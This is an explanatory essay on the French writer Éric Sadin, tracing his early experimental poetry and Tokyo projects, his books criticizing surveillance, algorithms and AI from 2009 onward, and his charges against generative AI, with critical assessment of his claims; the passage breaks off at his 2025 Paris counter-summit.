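# Éric Sadin: his career as a writer and his public criticism of AI

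## What did Éric Sadin do before he became a critic of digital technology?

Éric Sadin is a French writer and philosopher who has published a series of books criticizing digital technology since 2009. In February 2025 he set up a "counter-summit" on AI in Paris while France was hosting the official world summit. That October he published *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* ("The Desert of Ourselves"), an attack on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or code on request). According to his publisher's press sheet (L'Échappée, *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, 2025), he has a following, particularly in Latin America. The French daily Libération (2025) reported that some people see him as a prophet of doom and others as a whistleblower with second sight.

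He started out in experimental poetry. In the decade or so before 2009 he wrote poems and theory, edited a journal on art and technology, and made a group of works about Tokyo on paper, on the web and on DVD. Nearly all of this work dealt with how computers and networks were changing written language.

### Training and the journal éc/artS

Published sources give different years for Sadin's birth. The French defence ministry's digital library lists 1967 in its catalogue record for his book *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), while *Éric Sadin* (2019), a profile by the CCCB, an arts centre in Barcelona, lists 1972.

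His training is just as hard to establish. According to a short profile on the website of LAb[au], a Brussels group of artists and architects, he has a PhD in philosophy. But LAb[au]'s *Eric Sadin* gives no university, year or thesis title, and no second source for the degree has turned up. LAb[au] had written for Sadin's journal and spoken on a panel he chaired, so the group probably got the information from him. A simple mistake is therefore unlikely, but the profile doesn't independently confirm the degree. The Barcelona profile and HKW's *Éric Sadin* (2019), from the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, an arts centre in Berlin, both call him a philosopher without mentioning a doctorate.

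Sadin founded the journal éc/artS and, according to HKW, was its editor-in-chief from 1999 to 2003. The title puns on *écarts* (gaps, or departures from a norm) and the English word "arts", and the subtitle translates as "Artistic Practices & New Technologies". The second issue, on "Textualités & nouvelles technologies", ran to 383 pages and had an ISBN, like a book. The issue's date is uncertain, since LAb[au]'s *ec/art S* lists both 2000 and October 2001.

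Sadin edited that issue and wrote for it, and Carole Peclers designed it. The other contributors included the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, the architects Asymptote and Ammar Eloueini, the graphic designer Ruedi Baur, and the artists Maurice Benayoun, Gregory Chatonsky and Christa Sommerer. Few were poets or novelists, even though the issue was about text. Most designed spaces, signs or interactive installations, which suggests that Sadin was less interested in literature on a screen than in what happens to writing when it leaves the page altogether.

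He also moderated a panel on 15 December 2000 at a festival of urban multimedia art in Belfort, in eastern France. LAb[au]'s *Territorialités / textualités* lists the guests as Stiegler, Chatonsky, LAb[au] and Michael Joyce, an American pioneer of hypertext fiction, in which the reader moves through a story by choosing links. All but Joyce also contributed to the second issue.

### The poet as coordinator

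The earliest of Sadin's works that LAb[au] mentions is a 1997 text whose title is a single colon. It mixed poetry, theory and fiction. LAb[au] also prints the journal's name between two colons. By the time of the profile, Sadin had also published poems and theoretical pieces in more than fifteen journals.

Sadin set out his views on technology in these years most clearly in two papers for the International Symposium on Electronic Art (ISEA). The first, *Textual Mutation And Poetic Practices*, appeared in the catalogue of the 2000 symposium. Sadin starts from the claim that technical change is accelerating exponentially, so that new tools and data go out of date almost as soon as they arrive. He treats this as a change in human identity, which he thinks is itself becoming technical, rather than as the history of a separate domain called technology. In his view, the process affects work, trade,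 health, education and art.

He then singles out text as the one field where the change is upsetting every component at once: the figure of the author, the trade in documents, archives, libraries, intellectual property and reading habits. He attributes this to the combination of digital code, which can represent text, sound and image in the same form, and telecommunications networks, which can move that code anywhere almost instantly. The internet is the most prominent device to combine the two, but he considers it only one of many.

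Sadin calls the changes radical and disruptive, but he complains very little about them and doesn't say that anyone should resist them. He also does little to support his claim that language has never before been shaken up so rapidly. When he repeats it in 2002, he doesn't compare the changes with those brought by the printing press, the obvious rival.

He responded by founding a "writing agency", a name he meant fairly literally. LAb[au] calls it "agence_d'ecriture Eric.sadin & partnerS"; in *Complex Poetical Practices & New Technologies* (2002), his paper for ISEA, Sadin spells it agence_d'écritureS, with a registered-trademark sign. He reasoned that if the forces now shaping text lie in law, engineering, commerce and city planning, a poet working alone with syntax will miss most of them. He drew support from *Mille Plateaux* (1980), by the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari,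 who wrote that the real question for a writer is which other machine the literary machine must connect to in order to work.

In his paper in the ISEA2002 proceedings, Sadin explains that each project would begin with choosing a team to suit it. Some members would be specialists in language, such as linguists, semioticians (who study signs) and archivists. Others would come from neighbouring fields such as anthropology, law, graphic design and computer science, or from fields with no apparent link to writing; Sadin mentions biologists, choreographers and town planners. The team would investigate the conditions in which texts now circulate, such as who owns them, how libraries store them and how people read them. It would then build a text whose structure took those findings into account, after which the team could dissolve.

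The poet's job was to decide which expertise a project needed and to coordinate the people who had it, as equals. Sadin describes the poetic act as "freed from the value of 'talent' or subjective decision", and he prefers the idea of a programme to that of a work. The results could be texts arranged in physical space, websites that juxtaposed words and images, publications online or in print, or joint projects with architects and advertising agencies. Sadin writes that he would also use the agency's research in poems and theory that he composed alone.

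It is unclear how much of this happened. The paper is a plan, and Sadin names no finished project, collaborator or client in it. LAb[au] describes the agency as new and dedicated to collaborative "textual systems", which confirms that it existed but not that it produced anything. The works that can be dated after 2002 carry his own name.

### Tokyo in print, online and on film

In 2002 Sadin was a fellow of the Villa Kujoyama, a French artists' residence in Kyoto. He also spent long periods in Tokyo, which became the subject of his best-documented early work.

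The writer and sociologist Régine Robin gives the fullest account of that work in *La prolifération des signes* (2009). She says Sadin had already made a piece about New York, whose title she does not give, before he settled on Tokyo as the city where the changes he cared about had gone furthest. She also quotes his text "Surfaces urbaines/territoires textuels" ("urban surfaces/textual territories"), from the web proceedings of a Paris conference on network art, which Annick Bureaud's *Artmedia VIII* dates to 29 November to 2 December 2002. In that text, Sadin's interest in writing becomes an interest in cities. He argues that the most striking development since the arrival of the internet is the number of surfaces on which writing now appears, and he lists newspapers, posters, phones, giant screens, illuminated signs and even synthetic voices.

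The literary publisher P.O.L published Sadin's *Tokyo* in 2005. The book has no page numbers and almost no characters. Its subject is the French pronoun *on*, roughly "one" or "people in general". In one passage, *on* takes a Mitsubishi shower, shaves with a Mitsubishi razor, drives a Mitsubishi to a Mitsubishi bank and ends the week on a Mitsubishi massage couch. Robin counted the word LOGO 39 times on another page. Elsewhere, words are misspelled as in a text message that nobody has reread.

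Some of the book is funnier than this description suggests. In one short sequence about a dinner invitation, the hosts phone their guests and fax them a map, the guests accept by e-mail and announce their arrival by SMS, and the hosts watch them on a video screen at the door. The next day somebody sends a thank-you note on silk paper for the birthday present, a pink Sony organiser. There is also a faint story about a man strolling through Shinjuku while giant screens show Japan playing Cameroon at football. Each time he looks up, the screen is a different brand. Fragments of love stories appear near the end, most of them also conducted by voicemail and text message, and the book closes on the verb "to disconnect".

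Robin reads *Tokyo* as expressing worry about people who have no identity outside a world of brands and signals, and the passages she quotes support this reading. But her article is sympathetic, and parts of it come from her own book on megacities. She describes Tokyo as a city without traces or memory, covered in lettering that a Westerner cannot decode. This is a visitor's view of the city, and she never asks whether Sadin's might be too.

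A website called Aftertokyo continued the project. Visitors started from a map and chose entrances such as Vertigo, Logo, Pachinko (after the Japanese pinball game) and Screen, each of which opened fast, jerky clips of the city. Robin found the experience informative, playful and close to enchanting. A darker entrance, "Biomètre", dealt with iris scans and with DNA checks at the bank. Robin thinks its point is that the anonymity of the crowd is false, because machines record a person's route through the city and reduce that person to access codes and passwords. The site had closed by the time her article appeared.

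*Times of the Signs* (2007), from the Swiss publisher Birkhäuser, covers the same subjects in photographs and theory. Sadin told the magazine *Chronic'art* that he worked out its structure with two graphic designers, Philippe Delforges and Jérôme Grimbert. The book has about a hundred sequences, some purely visual, some crowded with pictures and captions, and some all text. They include airport departure boards, comic-book shops, metro tickets, commuters on the phone and aerial views of endless suburbs. Sadin also makes small sociological observations. Under a photograph of a huge screen, he remarks that such screens turn public places into spots where people watch television together. Opposite a set of busy crossings, he adds that giant screens rarely stand alone.

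According to Robin, Sadin's main thesis in the book is that electronic media do not eliminate paper, since flyers, comics, stickers and newspapers multiply alongside screens. The accompanying DVD, which runs a little over half an hour, makes the argument visually. Sadin splits the screen to show the same shot twice, or two related shots, side by side, until a viewer can't always tell a street from a video game.

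### Teaching and lectures

Institutions that have invited Sadin say he has taught a good deal, but they are vague about where. HKW says he has held many speaking and teaching positions at universities and research centres around the world. The Barcelona centre mentions teaching and research in different cities, both in its profile and in CCCB Lab's *Éric Sadin*, a second note in its online magazine. None of the three texts identifies a post, an art school or a university department.

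HKW names only one institution, Sciences Po, the political science university in Paris, and calls Sadin a "regular speaker" there, which suggests invited lectures rather than a job. None of these notes gives dates for the teaching, so some or all of it may have taken place after 2009. His documented roles in the earlier period are editor of éc/artS, Kyoto fellow and chair of the Belfort panel.

### Early interests in the later essays

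Language is the most obvious link between Sadin's early work and his later criticism. In 2000 he listed automatic translation among many novelties on the web. Twenty-five years later, his main subject is machines that produce language. According to L'Échappée's summary of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, people are handing over their most basic faculties to such systems, first of all the making of language and symbols. In his interview with Libération, he calls what the machines produce a "language of death" that will make the world uniform.

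Sadin's attitude changed a great deal between 2002, when he wanted poetry without talent or subjective decision, and 2025, when he feared for the human ability to speak and write. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, since the writing agency was to be staffed entirely by people and he never proposed that software should do the composing. But in the early paper he didn't discuss any faculty that people might lose. He also looked forward to research with advertising agencies, whereas in the *Libération* interview he warned that chatbots will pick the words most likely to move us, chiefly to sell us things.

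Sadin returns to the screens and voices of Tokyo in that same warning. Robin noticed how often synthetic voices in the 2005 book guide, caution and thank people. Those voices spoke to everyone in the station alike, whereas the systems Sadin describes in 2025 interpret how each person talks and adjust what they say to suit.

The meaning of "data" also changes. In the ISEA2000 paper, data are texts, sounds and pictures converted for travel over a network. On the Aftertokyo site, they are records about people, held by banks and read from the body. Robin may have sharpened this point with hindsight, because Sadin was already specialising in surveillance cameras and other forms of control by the time she wrote. His first critical essay on technology, *Surveillance globale*, came out in the same year as her article, and its subtitle describes it as an inquiry into "new forms of control".

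## What do his books from 2009 to 2021 argue?

Between 2009 and 2021 Sadin published eight essays on technology and society. He first wrote about surveillance technology, and by 2018 he was arguing that machines had started to tell people what to do. In 2020 and 2021 he turned to politics, asking why people no longer shared a common world and how they might run their own affairs.

The dates and publishers below come from the references in Thomas Sutherland's *Technocritique and its limits* (2025), a study of four of the books, and from Maxime Ouellet's *Réflexion sur la subjectivité numérique à partir d'Éric Sadin* (2023), a review essay on the last two.

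| Year | Title | Publisher | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | *Surveillance globale* ("Global Surveillance") | Climats | Surveillance by states and marketers |
| 2011 | *La Société de l'anticipation* ("The Society of Anticipation") | Inculte | Prediction of behaviour |
| 2013 | *L'Humanité augmentée* ("Augmented Humanity") | L'Échappée | Decisions handed to software |
| 2015 | *La Vie algorithmique* ("Algorithmic Life") | L'Échappée | Data as an authority on what is true |
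| 2016 | *La Silicolonisation du monde* ("The Silicolonisation of the World") | L'Échappée | The spread of Silicon Valley's model |
| 2018 | *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("Artificial Intelligence, or the Challenge of the Century") | L'Échappée | AI as a guide to action |
| 2020 | *L'Ère de l'individu tyran* ("The Age of the Tyrant Individual") | Grasset | The loss of a common world |
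| 2021 | *Faire sécession* ("Seceding") | L'Échappée | Self-governing collectives |

### From watching people to deciding for them

In a two-part interview with the French journal *Multitudes*, which covers the same ground as *Surveillance globale*, Sadin attributes the growth of surveillance partly to computer networks that had become sophisticated enough to follow behaviour closely. He also points to an unstable world, which had made data collection a strategic priority for governments, and to marketers, who hoped to use the digital traces of consumers' daily lives to guess what they wanted. One part of the interview is titled "Big Brother does not exist, he is everywhere", which fits an account in which no single authority does all the watching.

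*La Société de l'anticipation* is about the marketers' hope, and its subtitle refers to a "precognitive web". IHU (2020), a Brazilian institute that republished a long interview with Sadin, points out that the book appeared two years before Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies. This implied praise for Sadin's foresight fits his 2009 book better, since Snowden's documents mostly concerned states collecting data.

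In *L'Humanité augmentée* Sadin turns from the information machines hold to the decisions people let them make. He writes that people have surrendered their "decisional independence" to lines of code, and he foresees a "robotized administration of life". He thinks people delegate decisions because they expect machines to keep improving their lives, not because they are afraid. This hopeful attitude differs from the one the philosopher Günther Anders described in 1956, when he argued that people feel ashamed beside the superior things they have made.

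*La Vie algorithmique* adds the idea of a "regime of truth", a phrase associated with Michel Foucault for how a society decides what counts as true. Sadin's version has four parts: gathering information, analysing it in real time, detecting significant correlations and interpreting events automatically. A car insurer, for example, might record how a customer drives, compare the record at once with millions of others, find that late braking correlates with accidents and label the driver a bad risk, without anyone at the company having to assess the driver.

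Sadin objects to the monopoly of calculation, not to calculation itself. In *Manifesto contra a racionalidade algorítmica*, Grácio, Pernas and Ferreira (2024) treat his books of 2015, 2016 and 2018 as a trilogy. They quote his view that the conflict between this way of reasoning and others should be one of the main political struggles of the time.

### Silicolonisation and technoliberalism

Sadin uses "silicolonisation" to mean the worldwide spread of Silicon Valley's business model and outlook. The comparison with colonies is loose, because the colonised do much of the work themselves. According to *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin* (Pizarro Contreras, 2021), Sadin argues that Silicon Valley exports a model of civilisation, with willing helpers in industry, universities and think tanks. Politicians around the world then build their own "valleys" by promoting start-up incubators and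 digital hubs.

Sadin traces the model back to San Francisco in the 1960s. In his telling, the counterculture peaked with the Summer of Love in 1967. By then Clark Kerr, head of the University of California, was promoting a "knowledge industry" that would train experts for the military and business. The counterculture fell apart through internal quarrels and disasters such as the killing at the Altamont concert in 1969, and some of its wish for freedom passed into personal computing. An internet economy followed in the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, large-scale data collection gained a new purpose in national security. From 2007, the smartphone let companies reach each customer at any moment.

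A disappointed counterculture may explain why technology companies talk so much about liberation, but the smartphone better explains how their products reached so many people.

Sadin calls the resulting economic order technoliberalism. In it, companies use data and automation to seek profit from "every gesture, breath, and relationship". His examples include mirrors from the cosmetics company L'Oréal that analyse a person's face and recommend a product or a rest in the mountains.

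He criticizes start-ups especially harshly. He compares a young start-up to a pretty little animal that will try to crush all competition once it grows up. He also says that start-ups create few jobs and hide insecure work behind a youthful image.

### The argument about AI

Sadin's *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle*, published on 19 October 2018, starts from a change that he dates to about 2010. Until then, he says, people used digital technology to store, index and handle information, whereas now they use it to assess situations and determine what is true. His usual example is Waze, a navigation app that compares possible routes and picks the best one. He calls the authority of such systems "alētheic power", from the Greek *alētheia*, truth in the sense of unveiling. Sutherland hears an unmistakable echo of Martin Heidegger here, although Sadin seldom cites him.

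The power comes from people's trust, so the machines don't have to be right. In an article for the Argentine newspaper *Página/12* eight months before the book, Sadin (2018) corrects himself in mid-sentence, writing that some systems have the vocation of stating the truth, or rather, "we give it to them". He could therefore keep his theory while agreeing with Eduardo Febbro, who interviewed him for the same newspaper in 2020, that AI had been useless against Covid-19.

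Sadin then claims that a stated truth calls for a matching action. In an interview for the Argentine magazine *Revista Ñ* (Carmona, 2020), he distinguished exactness from truth. An exact statement only describes how things supposedly are, whereas a truth requires people to adjust to it. Waze, for example, tells the driver to turn left, while a paper map only shows the roads. Sadin compares this with religious truth, which consists of dogmas that people are expected to obey.

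This is too strong as a claim about truth in general, since knowing how many moons Jupiter has doesn't oblige anyone to act. It is a much better description of the kind of software Sadin discusses, which companies design to produce recommendations.

Speed makes the recommendation hard to question. A driver approaching a junction can't check the traffic on every other road, so in practice they can only trust the app or ignore it. Sadin writes that these systems push people to act quickly, "delegitimizing the specific time of human examination". He thinks speed affects whole societies in the same way. New products arrive before citizens have debated the last ones, and the industry compares the change to a tsunami, as if nobody had chosen it. He replies that artefacts are not part of any natural order, because people make them.

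Sadin argues that judgement is passing from people to systems that companies build for profit. In an interview with Jardinet (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, he says that tools for supporting decisions have become authorities that make them. In medicine, for example, he says a system that diagnoses can also prescribe, which gives drug companies a reason to pay for it to recommend their products.

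Governments also take part, hoping to automate public services, transport, education and justice with fewer staff. By opening public data, they let private companies organise more of collective life. Sadin calls the result an "automated invisible hand", after Adam Smith's image of the market. He thinks it ends politics, which for him means making uncertain choices together after conflict and deliberation. D'Addario (2020) quotes a typically sweeping version of this claim from the book, that history is ending now, with the general use of AI, and did not end with the fall of the Berlin Wall.

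It is less clear how far the transfer has gone. In 2019 Sadin told Jardinet that the "complementarity" of humans and machines was a fable. The following year, in an interview for the Spanish newspaper *El País*, he told Cortes (2020) that he did not deny this complementarity existed, but that everything would be different in five years.

### A job application

According to Cortes, Sadin introduces the 2018 book through a woman applying for a job. She follows instructions on her phone from the recruitment platform Pymetrics. She has to touch the screen when a red dot appears, sing a tune and recite the alphabet without stumbling. An animated penguin asks the questions, and she neither sees nor hears another person. Soon afterwards she receives a notification that she is not suitable for the next round. Cortes doesn't say whether the woman was a real applicant.

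The platform has measured a few small performances, but it presents the applicant's unsuitability as a fact. An employer could treat this finding as one opinion among several, but here the rejection comes in the same message, so quickly that nobody has read her file. She has no one to whom she could explain a hesitation. A recruiter would once have judged her, but now a system ranks applicants by what Sadin calls criteria of optimisation, such as how obedient, creative or hard-working they seem.

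Sadin admits that the employer gains efficiency, but he says an applicant might stammer and still be good at the job, or answer slowly because she thinks before she speaks. A better test could in principle correct these mistakes, but his main objection would remain. He told Jardinet that even a system free of bias would go on stating truths for commercial ends. Even if the test were perfectly accurate, the employer would have no judgment left to make, and the applicant would have nobody to persuade.

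### From suggestion to coercion

In his *Página/12* article, Sadin ranks systems by how firmly they direct people. The weakest level is incitement, such as an app that recommends a diet. Prescription is stronger, and his example is a system that decides whether a bank will grant a loan. In his interview with Febbro, which IHU republished, he calls this level "imperative" and includes the ranking of job applicants in it. The strongest level is coercion, which he finds mainly at work. He says employees in Amazon's warehouses take their orders from signals instead of a boss, while sensors measure what they do and software determines which movements they must make. He thinks this level deserves far more research and protest than it gets.

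The scale is useful, though it covers different relationships. Someone using a diet app can ignore its advice. A loan applicant receives no instruction, because the software directs the bank and the applicant has to accept the result. A warehouse worker receives the instruction personally and may be fired for ignoring it. The same software could belong at any of these levels, depending on who has power over whom, which supports Sadin's view that the problem is political.

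### Antihumanism and the algorithmic Leviathan

The subtitle of the 2018 book translates as "Anatomy of a Radical Antihumanism". In academic philosophy, antihumanism usually means doubting that a free, self-aware human subject exists. Sadin uses the word to mean treating human judgement and limits as defects for machines to correct. He had already complained in *La Silicolonisation du monde* that Silicon Valley regards hesitation, doubt and errors of judgement as shortcomings. He sees them as part of freedom, because a being that never doubted would have nothing to decide.

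He also rejects the term "artificial intelligence" because he thinks it suggests that machines have a natural right to replace human intelligence. *Éric Sadin y la inteligencia artificial como desafío mayor de la contemporaneidad* (Arroyo, 2025) describes how Sadin thinks the machines resemble people: engineers model them on the brain but aim to outdo it, copy only the abilities that particular tasks need, and let the systems act on their own conclusions. He thinks this leaves out most of intelligence, including sensitivity and the ability to live with uncertainty.

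He borrows from Thomas Hobbes to describe a society run in this way. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people should give up private violence to a sovereign, since otherwise they would live in a war of all against all. Under Sadin's "algorithmic Leviathan", people are expected to give up their monopoly on reasoning. Hobbes's subjects got peace in return, but Sadin thinks the new arrangement has only profitable and utilitarian aims, despite its promises of a better life. Pizarro Contreras adds that Hobbes's ruler was frightening, while the new one takes the form of a streaming recommendation or a polite voice assistant.

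The comparison is weakest on consent. Sadin says that people are voluntarily giving up their power to act, but also that they never agreed to the new authority. His scale suggests how both could be true, since people choose to install a navigation app but seldom choose how an employer will rank them. À contretemps' *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur* quotes his psychological explanation for people's willingness. He traces AI's appeal to a basic anxiety about uncertainty, because whenever people have to choose, they can choose wrongly.

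### What Sadin takes from Jacques Ellul

The book's French title alludes to *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954) by the French thinker Jacques Ellul. Ellul used *la technique* to mean a logic of efficiency, broader than machinery, that extends into every part of life, measures everything, and puts the search for the best means ahead of any question about ends. He is the central figure in *technocritique*, the French label for a varied line of writers since the eighteenth century who doubt that technical progress is progress for people. Sutherland argues that Sadin's basic framework comes from Ellul, although Sadin cites many other thinkers.

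Sadin told Carmona that Ellul had understood the scale of post-war industry very early, and that France in its boom years did not want to listen. But he thinks the world has since crossed three limits. Digital technology can now enter every part of life, it can steer behaviour, and technique has disappeared as a relatively autonomous field because economic interests now dictate its direction. The third is the most important for his theory. Ellul had held that technique was autonomous, above all from economics and politics. Andrada-Zurita (2023), in *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, also notes Sadin's break with Ellul on this point. Sadin's position gives his readers more to do, since they can oppose a company or a government policy more easily than a logic that runs by itself.

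The two men also differ on religion. Ellul was a Protestant who also wrote theology, and he believed that technique destroys the sacred and that people then worship technique instead. Sadin has no such faith, although he sees machines that imitate a caring companion as close to sacrilege.

They also disagree about how much anyone knows about human nature. Ellul wrote that "we do not understand very well what man is". Sadin is confident that everyone has a natural capacity for free judgement and creation, and he speaks of a "natural right to use our subjectivity". Sutherland found a passage in the earlier *Surveillance globale* in which Sadin dismisses as naive the idea of a pure human core that history has corrupted, but his later books rely on a very similar idea.

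### The forecast about chatbots

In 2018 Sadin predicted that chatbots and virtual assistants would become "almost exclusive interfaces" between people and digital systems, and even between people and "the real". He was thinking of Siri and smart speakers, four years before ChatGPT was released. He expected technology companies to compete to accompany each person constantly, so they could offer advice at the right moment. He called this ambition "power-kairos", from the Greek for the opportune moment.

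By 2025 Sutherland thought a forecast that might once have seemed fanciful was "increasingly plausible". *Conversational interfaces, tehcnolanguages and technoin-equalities* (2025), a journal article, likewise describes digital platforms promoting conversation as a more natural way to use computers. At the end of 2026, people's habits have moved in the direction Sadin predicted, but not yet as far. Many people now ask a chatbot for information, advice or a first draft, but they also still use websites, maps and video feeds, and they learn a great deal from each other. When Sadin named the competitors to Jardinet, he listed Google, Facebook, Amazon and Baidu, but not OpenAI, whose ChatGPT started the race.

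### Refusal and secession

In 2018 Sadin called for "a multitude of concrete, sustained, and cumulative acts" rather than another utopia to answer Silicon Valley's. Most of these acts were refusals, in areas such as work, schools and the law. He argued that people should reject devices that offend their dignity, and that those who see the systems in operation, for instance in hospitals, should contradict the industry's account with their own. In the applicant's case, recruiters might refuse to reject anyone whom no human being had met. Sadin does not give this example himself, and his own programme is often less specific.

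He put little hope in regulation. He told Carmona that liberal democracies write laws to support the data economy, so it is naive to expect those laws to restrain it. He also thought little of an ethics that stops at personal data, under which a company could protect every applicant's privacy and still let a machine choose among them.

*L'Ère de l'individu tyran* makes collective refusal look harder. According to Ouellet, Sadin argues that decades of broken liberal promises left people angry and mistrustful, while phones and social networks gave each person a sense of power and a place to vent. Sadin believes that many now recognise no authority beyond their own experience, and he sees this as a "new totalitarianism" that grows from below, without a ruler planning it.

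He tried to answer the problem a year later in *Faire sécession*. He wants to "institutionalise the alternative" by using public money to support collectives that manage their own affairs, somewhat like the protest camps French activists have set up on the sites of planned building projects. He also calls for taxes on financial transactions and on the profits of large companies, beginning with the digital giants. He rejects a return to the old welfare state with some ecology and citizens' assemblies added, and he doesn't put his faith in insurrection or national sovereignty either. Ouellet likes several of Sadin's proposals but objects that the collectives would depend on the state, while Sadin hardly discusses how the state works or who would make it fund them.

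## What does he say about generative AI, and what does he want done?

Sadin dates a break in human history to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. He says he hardly slept that night. In an interview with Jorge Fontevecchia for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* (2026), he said that machines had begun to take over tasks that had always required people's intellectual and creative faculties. He calls this the "intellectual and creative turn" of AI, a phrase he used in the subtitle of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*.

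### Three stages of delegation

Sadin says people have handed work over to machines in three stages. They handed over physical work first. Until about the 1950s, he told *Perfil*, people mostly built machines to move faster or lift heavier loads than a body could. He doesn't think this denied what human beings are, although factories did tend to turn workers into robots. People then handed over cognitive tasks, such as choosing a route or assessing a loan, and gave the results the authority he calls alētheic power. Now they ask machines to write, draw and compose for them.

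Sadin (2026) is harsher about the first stage in the book itself, *El desierto de nosotros mismos* (the Spanish edition), where he proposes renaming the Industrial Revolution "the first era of the dispossession of the masses" because craftsmen who had their own tools became machine attendants. He argues that higher wages, paid holidays and better housing later made the loss easier to accept, and that consumer credit, the internet and the smartphone each continued this exchange of abilities for comfort. He also writes that digital innovations described as "disruptive" have disrupted nothing.

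This makes it harder to see why he considers 2022 a break. He probably thinks that people gave up something new, above all speaking in their own name, but did so as willingly as they had given up other things before. He opens the book with a fable about nightingales, which learn to sing by listening to their elders and competing with each other. One morning, a few nightingales offer the others automata that will sing in their place. Nearly all the birds accept at once, pleased to have more time for other activities, though nobody can say exactly what those are.

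Sadin blames this attitude on utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill that the best action is the one that benefits people most. Mill fits this account poorly, since he ranked the use of the higher faculties above mere contentment, and the fable works better without the history of ideas. In *Eric Sadin*, Verdú's (2026) interview with him for the Spanish newspaper *El País*, Sadin dismissed the fear of a malevolent super-intelligence as adolescent, and he is far more worried that people are lazy.

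### The ghosts of *La Vie spectrale*

Sadin had written about generative AI once before, in *La Vie spectrale* ("The Spectral Life", 2023). *La vida espectral*, the Spanish translation (Sadin, 2024), begins with the ghost that appears to Hamlet and sends him to avenge his father. Sadin argues that smartphone apps have surrounded everyone with ghosts of this kind. Hamlet's ghost came rarely and had something important to tell him, whereas apps send people a constant stream of signals to react to.

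Sadin traces this life among ghosts to 9 January 2007, when Steve Jobs presented the iPhone. He calls that date, too, one of the key days in human history. He thinks the phone's constant connection, touchscreen and location tracking contributed, but that the apps mattered most because they gave people advice. He calls the result "algorithmic Shintoism", after the Japanese religion in which people ask spirits for protection and help.

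The book extends his earlier argument about machines that guide people by adding the body and what he calls the "generative turn" of AI. Sadin describes a "capitalism of the fixation of bodies", in which companies profit from people who stay put in front of screens, and he devotes one part of the book to relationships at a distance. The generative turn gets only one chapter, and the subtitle gives equal prominence to the metaverse (a shared virtual world). Two years later he published a book about generative AI.

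### A "language of death"

His first charge in *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* is that chatbots produce a pseudo-language, which he calls *thanatologos*, from the Greek words for death and speech. He told Libération that the system picks the word that has most often followed the previous one in past usage, so it tends to repeat what people have already written. People, he says, work by association. Each person connects thoughts differently, and nobody knows exactly what they will say a moment from now. He thinks this uncertainty is what makes language free.

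The description is too simple. A chatbot calculates probabilities from the whole preceding text, and it doesn't have to choose the most likely next word. In training, a model first learns to predict text, and developers then reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify. Unpredictability is also a poor test of freedom, because a developer can make a chatbot less predictable by changing a setting.

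Mathematics is a harder test. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July, work with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao judged in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

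Nobody had written these answers down before, so the machines cannot have been repeating them. Sadin is therefore wrong if he means that a system trained on past language can produce nothing new. He may still be right that chatbots make everyday prose more uniform, since even an original proof can be written in dull language.

The results also don't answer his worry that human faculties will fall idle, and some mathematicians now have a similar concern, that AI can solve a problem without leaving people with a better understanding of it. Twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Tao, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explained in *STOC 2027* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important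 problems without understanding them, and it now asks for a video in which an author explains the work.

He calls the economic side of the charge "linguistic capitalism", and he told Libération that companies pursue it in two ways. They sell subscriptions to machines that speak in people's place. They also want each user to form a close and continuous bond with a chatbot, whose well-chosen words can then steer the user towards a purchase. He points to people who already treat chatbots as psychological coaches, and says that some of these relationships have ended in suicide. The second method requires chatbots to use language persuasively, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they speak a dead language.

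### Images and work

Sadin's second charge, which he made to Libération, is that viewers will soon be unable to tell where an image came from or what kind of thing it is. He calls this "generalised indistinction". He thinks it is dangerous because a society needs common points of reference as well as common principles, and without them people stop understanding each other and violence becomes more likely.

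His example is a video of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu in a Gaza rebuilt as a "new Riviera". It illustrates the charge poorly, since he himself calls the video grotesque and there was little doubt about its origin. It better illustrates his related idea of the "phantasmatic image". Anyone can now turn a wish or a delusion into a picture, and once people have seen the picture, the idea starts to seem possible. This can happen even when viewers know the image is fake.

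Sadin's third charge is that AI will destroy jobs in services and culture. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that new technologies destroy some occupations and create others. Sadin accepts that this was often true but thinks it no longer is. Workers used to move from farms and factories into services, where most jobs, he says, require intellectual or creative ability. If machines supply that ability faster and more cheaply, he argues, displaced workers will have no fourth sector to move to.

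He says services account for over 70 per cent of jobs worldwide. That fits rich countries such as France, but the global share is closer to half. Many service workers are cooks, cleaners or nurses, whose work a chatbot can't do, although Sadin expects humanoid robots to take on many everyday tasks soon. New occupations could also appear within the service sector, without the need for a fourth sector. Sadin identifies a real difference from earlier automation, but he doesn't show that replacement jobs cannot appear.

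Sadin lists literary translators, dubbing actors, animators, photographers, graphic designers and composers among the cultural workers at risk. He also expects people to generate novels, series and songs to suit their own tastes, a habit he calls "self literature", "self cinema" and "self music". For Sadin, art means taking an interest in how another person sees the world, so someone who orders a story to fit their own feelings has given up on art.

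He groups these losses under the word "anhumanity", a condition in which people intervene less and less in the course of events. He rejects the fashionable term "technofascism" because fascism needs an authoritarian state that imposes a single order. He sees instead a coalition of interests in which technology companies want profit, politicians want growth, employers and public bodies want lower costs, and billions of users want convenience and entertainment.

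### The Paris counter-summit

Before the book came out, Sadin tried to build opposition through a counter-summit, which he organised with the National Union of Journalists (SNJ). It took place on the afternoon of 10 February 2025 at the Théâtre de la Concorde, near the official summit at the Grand Palais.

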